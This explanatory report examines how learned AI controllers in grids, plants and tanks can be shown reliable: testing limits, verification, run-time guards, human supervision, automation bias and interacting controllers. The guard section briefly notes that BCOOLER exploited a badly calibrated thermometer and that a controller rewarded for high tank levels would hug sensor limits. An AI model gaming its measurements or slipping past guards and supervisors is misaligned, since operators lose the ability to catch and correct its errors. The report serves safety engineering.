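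These results don't entirely rule out measuring software reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, although it is unlikely to be practical in every case. Testing can demonstrate lower reliability targets. A hundred controllers could accumulate the 300,000 hours needed for the SIL 1 limit in about four months. For a function that acts only on demand, 3,000 realistic trials without a failure would show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. Testing alone might therefore provide adequate evidence for a learned controller in a building or a wastewater tank.

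### Pooling a fleet

Pooling the operating hours of many identical controllers shortens the time needed to observe rare failures. If 10,000 run at once, they accumulate 30 million hours in about four months. But pooling can still take too long when the failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli considered a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At exactly that rate, 10,000 copies would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

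For less extreme targets, the difficulty is whether hours from different units can be counted as one test. Every unit has to run the same software, and the conditions have to match those of future use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical, not just similar. They give the example of a program with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. The combination never appears in the operating records, so millions of trouble-free hours don't show how the program will behave at a site where it sometimes occurs. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

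Someone also has to notice every failure. Failures are harder to notice in a controller than in a valve, because other equipment often compensates for the controller's mistakes. If a learned controller sends a power station the wrong instruction on a day when the governors have plenty of spare capacity, the grid's frequency hardly changes and nobody records a failure. The same instruction could cause a blackout on a day with less spare capacity.

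Units that face the same event at the same time also provide less evidence than their hours suggest. If 10,000 controllers in one region get through ten ice storms without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failing in such a storm is still about 26 per cent. More controllers in the same region would barely lower this bound, because they would face the same ten storms.

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a human driver, using many versions of the software. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 14 million hours. Few other operators of learned systems have comparable operating experience.

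### Why changing conditions and retraining make it worse

A controller's failure rate is an average over the conditions it meets, so it can rise when the conditions change and the software doesn't. Suppose a controller fails once in 100 million hours in familiar conditions and once in 1,000 hours in unfamiliar ones. If one hour in a million is unfamiliar, the overall rate is

1 ÷ 100,000,000 + (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1 in 91 million hours

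If new data centres or hotter summers make one hour in 10,000 unfamiliar to the AI, the failure rate rises tenfold, to about 1 in 9 million, and years of earlier operation would not have revealed the increase in advance.

Distribution shift affects ordinary software too, but engineers can more easily predict how a written rule will respond to new conditions. A learned controller can also change the conditions it operates in. If it saves money by running power lines closer to their limits, the grid will spend more time in states that were rare when people ran it, and records from that period will no longer represent how the grid operates.

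The natural remedy is to retrain the controller on newer data, but this undermines the evidence from its past operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad bug fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only direct way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time again. Engineers can sometimes show that changing a few lines of ordinary software doesn't affect the rest of the program, but retraining can change every number in a network.

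If a company retrains its controllers every month, 10,000 units complete only 7.3 million hours on each version. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 2.4 million hours, and it never gets lower because each new version restarts the count. The company would need about 41,000 units to show a rate below one in ten million hours before the next update. It could stop updating the software instead, but the controller would become less suited to the grid as the grid changes. Engineers could also argue that each version is at least as safe as the last, but they would need evidence for that.

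### Simulation and backup versions

Simulators can run much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli recognised that this helps most with slow systems. If a controller makes one decision every five minutes and a computer can simulate each decision in a tenth of a second, their formula implies that one computer would need about 380 years to reach the first expected failure at a rate of one in a billion ten-hour missions. A thousand computers would need less than five months, or about three times that for 95 per cent confidence. This was unrealistic in 1993 but is affordable now.

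*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) returns to an earlier argument and accepts that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the test itself, including whether it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For a learned controller, the simulator is the weakest part of the test. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator omits something that would make the controller fail, a billion simulated hours can't reduce that chance. They only increase certainty about how the controller behaves in the simulator.

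Another idea is to have several teams build separate versions and let them vote. If three versions each fail once in a million decisions, and their failures are unrelated, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli report an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers make similar mistakes on them. There is even less reason to expect networks trained on the same data to fail independently, so multiplying the failure probabilities of the ten networks in the BCOOLER building trials wouldn't be a justified way to estimate how often they would all fail together.

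### Proving properties of a neural network

Engineers don't need statistics if they can prove that a program never does a certain thing. The best-known attempt to prove this kind of claim about neural networks involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a hard turn.

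In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about neural networks. One statement was that a collision-avoidance network for aircraft never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within a given range of distances and speeds. Reluplex searches for any input in that range that would make the statement false, without trying examples one by one. If it can show that there is none, the statement is true for every input in the range, including those nobody has tested.

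Each of the 300 internal nodes computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs

max(0, z)

A node is therefore either off or passing its sum on unchanged. Once the state of every node is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex rules out most combinations without examining them one by one. It proved several statements, found inputs that made others false, and ran out of time on some.

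Each ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 adjustable numbers. Newer tools can handle image-recognition networks with millions, but they usually prove something much narrower, for example that slightly changing the brightness of one picture won't change the network's answer. Verification is therefore realistic for a small controller that reads a few dozen measurements and adjusts local voltage. A large language model has many billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody knows how to write "gives safe advice" as a mathematical condition on its input and output.

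A proof also covers only the properties someone specified. Proving that each piece of advice is sensible doesn't prove that a series of them will keep two aircraft apart, which also depends on how the aircraft respond. Littlewood and Strigini warned that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. Verifiers for neural networks, for example, often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers, and researchers have since used the rounding to make a network break a property that a verifier had "proved". Verification can still rule out whole classes of error that testing might miss, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

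### Guarding the controller

The standard form of run-time assurance is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the equipment. A simple, well-verified controller stands by, and a decision module chooses between them. The switching rule is

use the complex controller only if, whatever it does before the next check, the simple controller could still keep the system safe

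For the water tank with the 10-metre wall, the simple controller closes the inlet valve, which takes 60 seconds and works from any level up to 9.4 metres. If the decision module checks the level every five seconds, the water could rise another 5 centimetres before the next check, so the module has to switch to the simple controller at 9.35 metres.

Switching is abrupt, and a learned controller that keeps reaching the limit would keep losing control. A safety filter intervenes more gently by changing each command as little as possible. Engineers define a margin *b*, which is positive while the system is safe, and require

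rate of change of b ≥ −k·b

This barrier condition lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never reaches zero. The constant *k* determines how early the filter intervenes.

For the tank, let *x* be the level in metres and *b* = 9.4 − *x*. Suppose the tank's floor covers 100 square metres, so that an inflow of 1 cubic metre a second raises the level by 1 centimetre a second, and *k* is 0.01 per second. In the worst case no water is leaving, and the condition becomes

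inflow ≤ 9.4 − x (in cubic metres a second)

At 8 metres the filter would allow 1.4 cubic metres a second, more than the pipe can deliver, so it doesn't restrict the learned controller. At 9 metres the cap is 0.4, so the filter would reduce a command of 0.7 to 0.4 and leave a command of 0.2 unchanged. The cap falls by at most 0.01 cubic metres a second every second, and the valve can reduce the flow by about 0.017 every second, fast enough to follow the cap down.

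A guard like this greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose engineers show that a learned controller drives the tank towards an overflow less than once in 100,000 hours, and that the guard fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the tank overflows less than once in 100 million hours. Testing the combination directly would take 300 million hours, but testing the parts takes 300,000 hours and 3,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini had recommended the same approach for conventional software, with critical functions in separate, simple subsystems. They cited guidance for Britain's nuclear industry under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add other protection.

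The risk of an overflow depends on how often the controller relies on the guard. If the controller reaches the limit once a week, a guard that fails once in 1,000 demands will let the tank overflow about once every 19 years on average. Operators should therefore treat the guard intervening more often as a warning, even if it has worked every time.

### Where a guard fails

A guard can act only on what it measures. If the level sensor reads 0.7 metres too low, the filter will hold the reading just under 9.4 metres while water spills over the 10-metre wall. A learned controller makes this more likely if it is rewarded for filling the tank as high as possible, because it will spend much of its time near the limit, where a small sensor error can cause an overflow. BCOOLER exploited a badly calibrated thermometer in much the same way. A separate high-level switch helps if it doesn't share the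 sensor's fault.

The guard also depends on a correct model of the equipment. If storm water can enter the tank through a second pipe, closing the inlet valve isn't enough, and the proof that the tank can't overflow no longer holds. An engineer can inspect a tank for other pipes, but for many larger systems nobody knows exactly where the dangerous region begins. Whether a grid can recover from the loss of a line depends on the demand, the generators running, the flows on other lines and the settings of thousands of devices. Engineers can estimate the boundary by simulation, but a guard that uses the estimate can fail if the simulation is wrong. They can add a wide margin, but this gives up some of the savings that justified the AI.

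A guard may still be possible on a grid, even though a grid has no harmless off state. An airliner can't stop in mid-air either, but the Boeing 777 has a simpler set of flight-control laws that can take over from the normal ones. On a grid, governors and conventional generation control could take over from a learned controller in the same way. The guard would have to keep the learned controller from ever leaving the grid in a state from which these simpler controls couldn't recover.

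One such rule would be to always keep enough spare capacity to replace the largest power station. A guard can easily check this without machine learning. But when lightning set off Britain's power cut of August 2019, the grid lost more generation than the scheduled automatic reserve could replace. A guard enforcing the scheduled level would have raised no alarm a minute before the lightning struck. Engineers can reasonably trust run-time assurance where they can measure the danger and know a safe response from every permitted state. On a national grid, they can do both for some limits, such as the rating of a line, but not for the stability of the whole system.

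### The objection that nothing else meets the standard

Advocates of AI can fairly point out that the software it would replace was never proved safe to these levels. Aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours did not apply to software faults. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation software guidelines of the time, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because no available method could give enough confidence in the result. *Design for validation*, a paper on digital flight controls, quotes a British regulator that had certified the Airbus A320 and admitted it couldn't fully verify the aircraft's software.

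Following recommended development practices, the substitute for proof, is also weaker evidence than it looks. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of the safety standard IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what developing a system to a given safety integrity level shows about its reliability. They also complained that nobody collected evidence on how often the recommended practices work. Safety engineers therefore can't claim that conventional software meets a standard that learned software fails. Much of the confidence in conventional software came from its record in use, which can also mislead. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

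But the objection doesn't show that conventional and learned software deserve equal trust. An engineer can read a conventional governor's rule, keep it simple, and change one part at a time. A learned controller has fewer of these advantages, and retraining may make its past record irrelevant. Simplicity matters more than whether the software is learned, so a conventional program with millions of lines may be no easier to justify than a small verified neural network.

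The argument from comparison with people is stronger. Handbooks of human reliability typically estimate the chance of a slip in a routine task, such as operating the wrong switch, at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that where people are known to be quite error-prone, as in surgery, a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. If operators at a plant make a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 hours, 300,000 failure-free hours are enough to show that a learned controller is at least as good. Requiring a billion hours before it could replace the operators would keep the more dangerous option in place.

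That argument applies only to jobs people do. No person balances a grid in the first ten seconds after a generator trips, so a learned system for that job has to match governors and relays. People also work inside systems designed to catch their mistakes, with alarms, interlocks and colleagues. An AI that makes fewer errors than an operator could still cause more accidents if its errors get past those defences. The fair test is to compare the safety of the whole plant with and without the AI, and the required failure rate should come from that comparison.

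### Technical standards in 2026

Engineers who want to use AI in a safety function still have little agreed guidance. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above. In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that describes methods but sets no requirements. A joint working group that includes the committee behind IEC 61508 is turning the report into a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, according to ANSI's *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*.

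According to BSI, the British standards body, the specification covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The second is the easiest to assess because engineers can use existing methods for the conventional part. For AI inside the safety function, they still need a way to show that the AI fails rarely enough. ISO/IEC registered the part that will contain the requirements as a project in May 2024. A separate part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

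Aviation started earlier, in 2019, with a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), examined whether existing standards suit machine learning. It concluded that they are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* in Aviation Week.

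The committee's new standard, called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, covers the development and assurance of aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. A public consultation on the draft opened in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had listed 31 December 2026.

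These documents will give manufacturers and assessors a common way to decide what data, tests and documentation a learned system needs, but they can't reduce the 30 million hours. Unless someone collects evidence on how often systems built to the new rules fail, the rules will have the same limitation as IEC 61508, which engineers can follow to build software but can't use to predict how reliable it will be.

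## Whether human supervisors can catch the errors

Companies that can't prove a learned controller safe usually have a person approve its actions or stand ready to override them, and some laws require this. The safeguard works only if that person notices a bad decision, knows what to do instead and has time to do it. Psychologists began studying how well people supervise automated systems decades before control rooms used AI for advice. Their results suggest that people are poor at catching rare, fast failures but may do better with slow ones.

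### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, and then leave those operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate. These tasks are the hardest, and automation takes away the routine work that kept operators in practice for them.

Skill at manual control fades without use, so an operator who has watched an automatic system for years may be a novice again. An experienced operator can raise a temperature smoothly to a new value with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and sets the temperature swinging. Operators usually have to take over because something has already gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. If the temperature then swings, they may not know whether the fault or their own corrections are causing it.

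Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. A utility that installs an AI adviser today likewise has staff who remember doing the work without it, so a few years of good results don't show how their successors would cope.

Operators also need time to take over from an automated system. In manually controlled plants, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over because of an alarm has to act without this preparation.

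Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

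A working controller can also hide a fault. If a tank springs a leak, the level controller opens the inlet valve further, and the level stays on target. The operator sees nothing unusual until the leak outpaces the flow through the fully open valve and the level starts to fall.

Bainbridge called the human monitor's task impossible. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge was writing about conventional automation, whose rules an operator could at least study afterwards, whereas a learned controller has no written rules.

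*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes an arrangement in which AI has full control and operators ideally never need to intervene, but must be able to take over "with the finest granularity of control" after a fault. If Bainbridge is right, years without intervening would leave them poorly prepared to do so.

Medicine provides some evidence of skill loss. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The fall appeared within months, but the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so other changes may explain part of it.

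### Losing track of the process

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether supervisors also lose track of what is happening. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then made it fail. People who had a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control people kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it, which can happen even while a supervisor is watching the screen.

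In a follow-up experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task with different levels of automation. The automation failed several times. Performance improved when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation was working. After a failure, people recovered less well if they hadn't been carrying out the actions themselves.

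One compromise is to automate only part of the task so that people stay involved. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) reports that few researchers had tested this idea systematically and that their results were mixed. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made failures harder to handle, especially once the automation chose actions as well as analysing information.

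Even if AI only advises, how prepared operators are to work without it depends partly on the kind of advice it gives. An operator who gets a forecast of tomorrow's demand still has to decide which power stations to start, but one who gets a recommended switching order has little left to decide. An operator who receives such recommendations all day is more likely to be unprepared when they stop.

### Following bad advice

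Automation bias leads people to act on an automated system's wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, with or without an automated aid that was usually right. Both groups had instruments that showed the problems they had to respond to. When the aid gave no alert about a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid on the same problems.

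In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice in the control room of a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, split them into four groups, and analysed the results of 87. The first group had ordinary alarms. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, and the third had that system plus on-screen procedures. The fourth had all this and an AI adviser, which detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and listed the steps to take.

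In the two simpler faults, people with the AI adviser reacted and recovered faster than people who had only the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. In the hardest fault, when a reactor was overheating and alarms flooded the screen, the adviser made little measurable difference. Filtering the alarms seemed to reduce errors in that emergency, but the result was not especially strong, and the researchers made about 30 comparisons between each pair of groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The evidence that the adviser saved time in the simpler faults is much stronger.

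None of the three scenarios included wrong advice. The experiment therefore shows that good advice can help, at least among students, but it didn't test whether operators would catch bad advice. The adviser's design could affect whether they do. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an adviser for the same kind of simulator, with a box that blinks whenever the suggestion changes. The blinking draws attention to good advice, but it could also distract people from a reading that contradicts bad advice.

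Medical researchers have directly tested how doctors respond to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
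|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. Still, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. If grid operators did no better, their approval would stop fewer than half of an AI's errors, whereas protective equipment at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, has to work at least nine times in ten.

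People did better in a study of X-ray images, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025). Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, though it fell by 9.6 points among students. On these figures, the AI would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about a quarter of the time. The loss may have been smaller in this study because participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

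Experience seems to help people resist automation bias. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* measured this bias among people diagnosing ear infections, using an index on which values above 1 mean that the AI misled them. Medical students scored 1.4, and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. But these doctors had gained much of their experience without AI. If AI advice stops the next generation from gaining such experience, this protection will gradually disappear.

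Language models may make the problem worse because they can state wrong answers fluently and confidently. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but untested in the studies it reviewed. A randomised study cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* did find automation bias among physicians using language models.

How doctors diagnose patients is an imperfect guide to how operators run a plant. Operators work in teams and can often watch the plant respond to what they do, which gives them another chance to notice a mistake. But they see errors less often than the doctors, who got 12 wrong suggestions in 40, so they have less reason to stay suspicious.

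### From checking to pressing the button

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in grid operations describes how operators can slip from checking recommendations to simply approving them. Suppose an operator receives 20 recommendations a shift, one in 1,000 is bad, and each takes five minutes to check. Finding one error will take an average of 83 hours of checking over 50 shifts. For most of that time, a colleague who approves everything immediately will have the same error record and get more done.

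According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve every decision is the strongest but slowest form of human control, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. Managers can unintentionally make this worse if they cut staff because the AI has made the work faster. The remaining operators then can't go back to checking properly, even if they want to.

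Telling supervisors to pay attention won't help much. Bainbridge cited a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Thorough checking can use up the time the AI was supposed to save.

### Three accidents

Each of these accidents shows a different way supervision can fail, though none involved a learned controller running a power grid or a plant.

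On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2.14 p.m. without the operators knowing. Between 3.05 and 3.41 p.m., three of the region's main power lines failed after touching trees, and no alarm sounded. Other companies phoned to report trouble, but the operators saw little on their own screens to make them believe it. Just after 4 p.m., the failures spread out of control, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the collapse. The operators had enough time to do this but didn't know they needed to.

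Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS, a conventional program, relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor gave false readings. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash. It had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to such a fault within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten. The second crew had been told about MCAS and cut power to the motor that moved the tail, but by then the plane was going so fast that they couldn't move the tail back by hand.

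In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and didn't predict her path. The safety driver, whose job was to take over, had been looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash, and criticised Uber for failing to guard against complacency in its drivers. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of staff in each test car from two to one.

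### Why most warnings would be false

A company could have a second program check the controller's decisions and alert the operator to suspicious ones. This spares the operator from watching constantly, but when errors are rare, nearly all the alerts will be false. The probability that an alert is real is

p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong decisions the checker catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions it flags by mistake.

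Suppose the controller makes one error in 10,000 decisions, and the checker catches 99 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct decisions. In a million decisions, the checker would catch 99 of the 100 errors and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 correct decisions. That is 101 false alerts for every real one, so an operator who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 99 per cent of the time.

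Whether an operator can cope with this depends on how often the controller acts. A controller that decides every five minutes would produce about three alerts a day, with a real error every five weeks. An operator could investigate that many, although it would be hard to stay patient through a hundred false alerts in a row. A controller that decides every second would produce about 870 alerts a day, or one every 100 seconds, which is too many for anyone to investigate.

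The fewer errors the controller makes, the less likely each alert is to be real. If the controller erred once in 100,000 decisions, there would be about 1,010 false alerts for every real one. For half the alerts to be real, the checker's false-alarm rate would have to be about as low as the controller's error rate. An AI system can also raise false alarms about the plant itself. CISA and its partners warn that these alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

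A second, independent check can help. If an operator investigates each alert and is also right 99 per cent of the time, about half of the alerts the operator confirms will be real. But the operator has to use different evidence from the checker, such as another sensor or a call to someone on site, because looking at the same data again mostly repeats the same mistake.

### What people do well

Supporters of automation argue that people cause most accidents. *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations* (Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon, 2021) quotes a NERC page that says human error is "often cited" as the main cause of up to 80 per cent of accidents in complex, high-risk systems. *Automation*, a NASA report, says industries have introduced automated decision aids explicitly to reduce such errors.

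The 80 per cent figure leaves out the accidents that people prevented, and it can include cases where the design gave someone a nearly impossible job, so it doesn't show that removing people would prevent 80 per cent of accidents. The NTSB named the Uber driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash in Tempe, but a company that asks people to watch a screen or a road for hours should expect some of them to stop paying attention. Bainbridge noted that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble, and that people who had collected figures on these errors were reluctant to publish them.

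People do rescue systems in situations nobody planned for. The evening before the first 737 MAX crash, another crew flew the same plane with the same fault. They had never heard of MCAS either, but they switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

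Some working arrangements make such rescues more likely. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. If staff at the chemical plant in Yokkaichi ran the distillation column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, the plant would lose only about 1 per cent of the AI's steam savings. Simulators can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended using them to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems rather than set responses.

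The AI can also display a confidence rating for each recommendation, so that operators know where to look. Suppose it marks 5 per cent of its recommendations as uncertain, and these contain 80 per cent of its errors. An operator who receives 20 recommendations a shift would then need to check only about one thoroughly to have a chance of catching most errors. This fails if the AI gives wrong recommendations a high confidence rating, which can happen in conditions unlike its training data. Operators should therefore also check a random sample of the high-confidence recommendations, ideally by making their own decision before seeing the AI's.

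People also need standing permission to stop the AI, so that they don't have to phone a manager first, as operators did in Yokkaichi.

### Where supervision can work

Whether a human supervisor can catch an error depends more on the time between a bad decision and its harm than on the kind of AI. The boundaries below are approximate, and a well-designed display or a practised team can shift them.

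| Time before harm | Example | What a supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about 10 seconds | Balancing a grid just after a power station fails | Almost nothing; automatic protection has to act |
| 10 seconds to a few minutes | Disconnecting customers in an emergency | Carry out a practised response to a clear alarm |
| About 10 minutes to several hours | Cooling a building; scheduling power stations | Work out what is wrong and take over |
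| Days or longer | Maintenance plans; connection studies | Check the evidence and consult colleagues |

Bainbridge concluded that a process that can fail within seconds needs reliable automatic protection, and that people shouldn't build it if they can't provide that protection and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Adding an override button to such a process makes someone responsible for a failure they don't have time to prevent.

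Advice works best when the AI supplies information and the operator still has to make the decision, especially if the operator has hours to make it. Requiring approval for each action can work for a few important decisions a day, such as taking a transmission line out of service, but it is a weak safeguard for hundreds of routine ones. Remote staff also need to keep up when many requests arrive at once, which Waymo's staff could not do during the San Francisco power cut.

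When an AI operates within enforced limits, people can supervise it more effectively by monitoring those limits than by watching individual actions. Each day they can check how often the limits overrode the AI, whether two sensors still agree, and whether the process is drifting towards conditions absent from the AI's training. These checks suit people better because they allow time to think and don't depend on catching one bad command among thousands. Without such limits, human supervision can protect against the AI's errors only if the process is slow enough for someone to reverse the damage.

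A company that relies on its operators as a safeguard should measure how many errors they catch. It can insert bad recommendations among long runs of good ones in simulator sessions, and record how many the operators reject and how quickly. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the live system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. If operators reject six in ten bad recommendations in the simulator, the company can credit them in its safety case with stopping at most about 60 per cent of such errors. People on a quiet night shift are probably less alert than people who know they are being tested.

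## How failures spread between automated systems

An operator who could take over from one faulty controller may be unable to take over from a thousand that fail in the same minute. Testing a single controller doesn't rule this out, because controllers that work well alone can disturb one another, and copies of the same software can all make the same mistake at once.

### Controllers that disturb one another

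Suppose a grid is 100 MW short of power, and a large battery's controller corrects half of the gap at each step. The gap falls to 50 MW, then to 25 MW, and soon almost disappears. Now suppose five such batteries respond to the same measurement, and none allows for the others. Each adds 50 MW, so together they turn a shortfall of 100 MW into a surplus of 150 MW. At the next step they cut 375 MW and leave a shortfall of 225 MW. If *N* controllers each correct a share *g* of the gap, every step multiplies the gap by

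1 − N·g

The gap shrinks if *N*·*g* is between 0 and 2, and grows if *N*·*g* is above 2. One battery would pass any test of this kind, and so would three together, but with five the swings grow until protective equipment disconnects something.

Grid engineers avoid this problem among governors because they know how each governor responds and can add up the responses. Predicting the combined response is harder with learned controllers from several vendors, because each controller's response varies with conditions and may be a trade secret.

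Forecasts can also interfere with each other. If hundreds of battery owners train models on the same price records, the models may all predict the same expensive hour, and the owners' combined sales will then push the price down. The forecasts are accurate while few batteries act on them, but when many do, the controllers themselves cause a distribution shift, meaning that prices no longer follow the patterns in the training data.

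### RAND's simulated grid

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, simulated what happens as more companies on a grid adopt AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, used a model with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators, which supply groups of consumers, decide how much to take. Each player pursues its own payoff, but all of them lose heavily if supply and demand don't match. The researchers tracked the overall result:

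welfare = benefit of using power − cost of producing it − λ × (gap between supply and demand)

Here λ is large enough that any mismatch is heavily penalized. At each step the program picks one player at random to change its output or demand. The player usually chooses a good action but sometimes a bad one. An action worth *d* less than the best one is e^(−T·d) times as likely to be chosen as the best, so a higher *T* means fewer bad choices.

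The researchers gave the AI players one of four advantages at a time: considering every possible action while other players considered only small changes, acting more often, losing their network connection less often, or choosing the best action more reliably. Each side had 1 to 12 AI players, and the researchers ran each combination 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time.

Problems arose only with the wider choice of actions. With three AI players on each side, welfare rose quickly and stayed fairly stable. As the number of AI players grew, more runs fell from the best result, about 0 on the model's scale, towards a much worse one, about −4.5 million. In the basic version of the model, no run recovered from the worse result.

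The cause was the size of the mistakes. Suppose an ordinary player can change its output by at most 10 MW at a time, and an AI player by 200 MW. Correcting an AI player's bad choice may take 20 ordinary moves, and another AI player may make a second mistake before then. An ordinary player's mistake is small enough for the next player to correct.

Limiting the AI players to small changes prevented the collapse, but welfare settled at about −970,000, compared with about −15,000 when a few AI players had free choice. The best arrangement in this model was a few AI players with free choice among many players without it.

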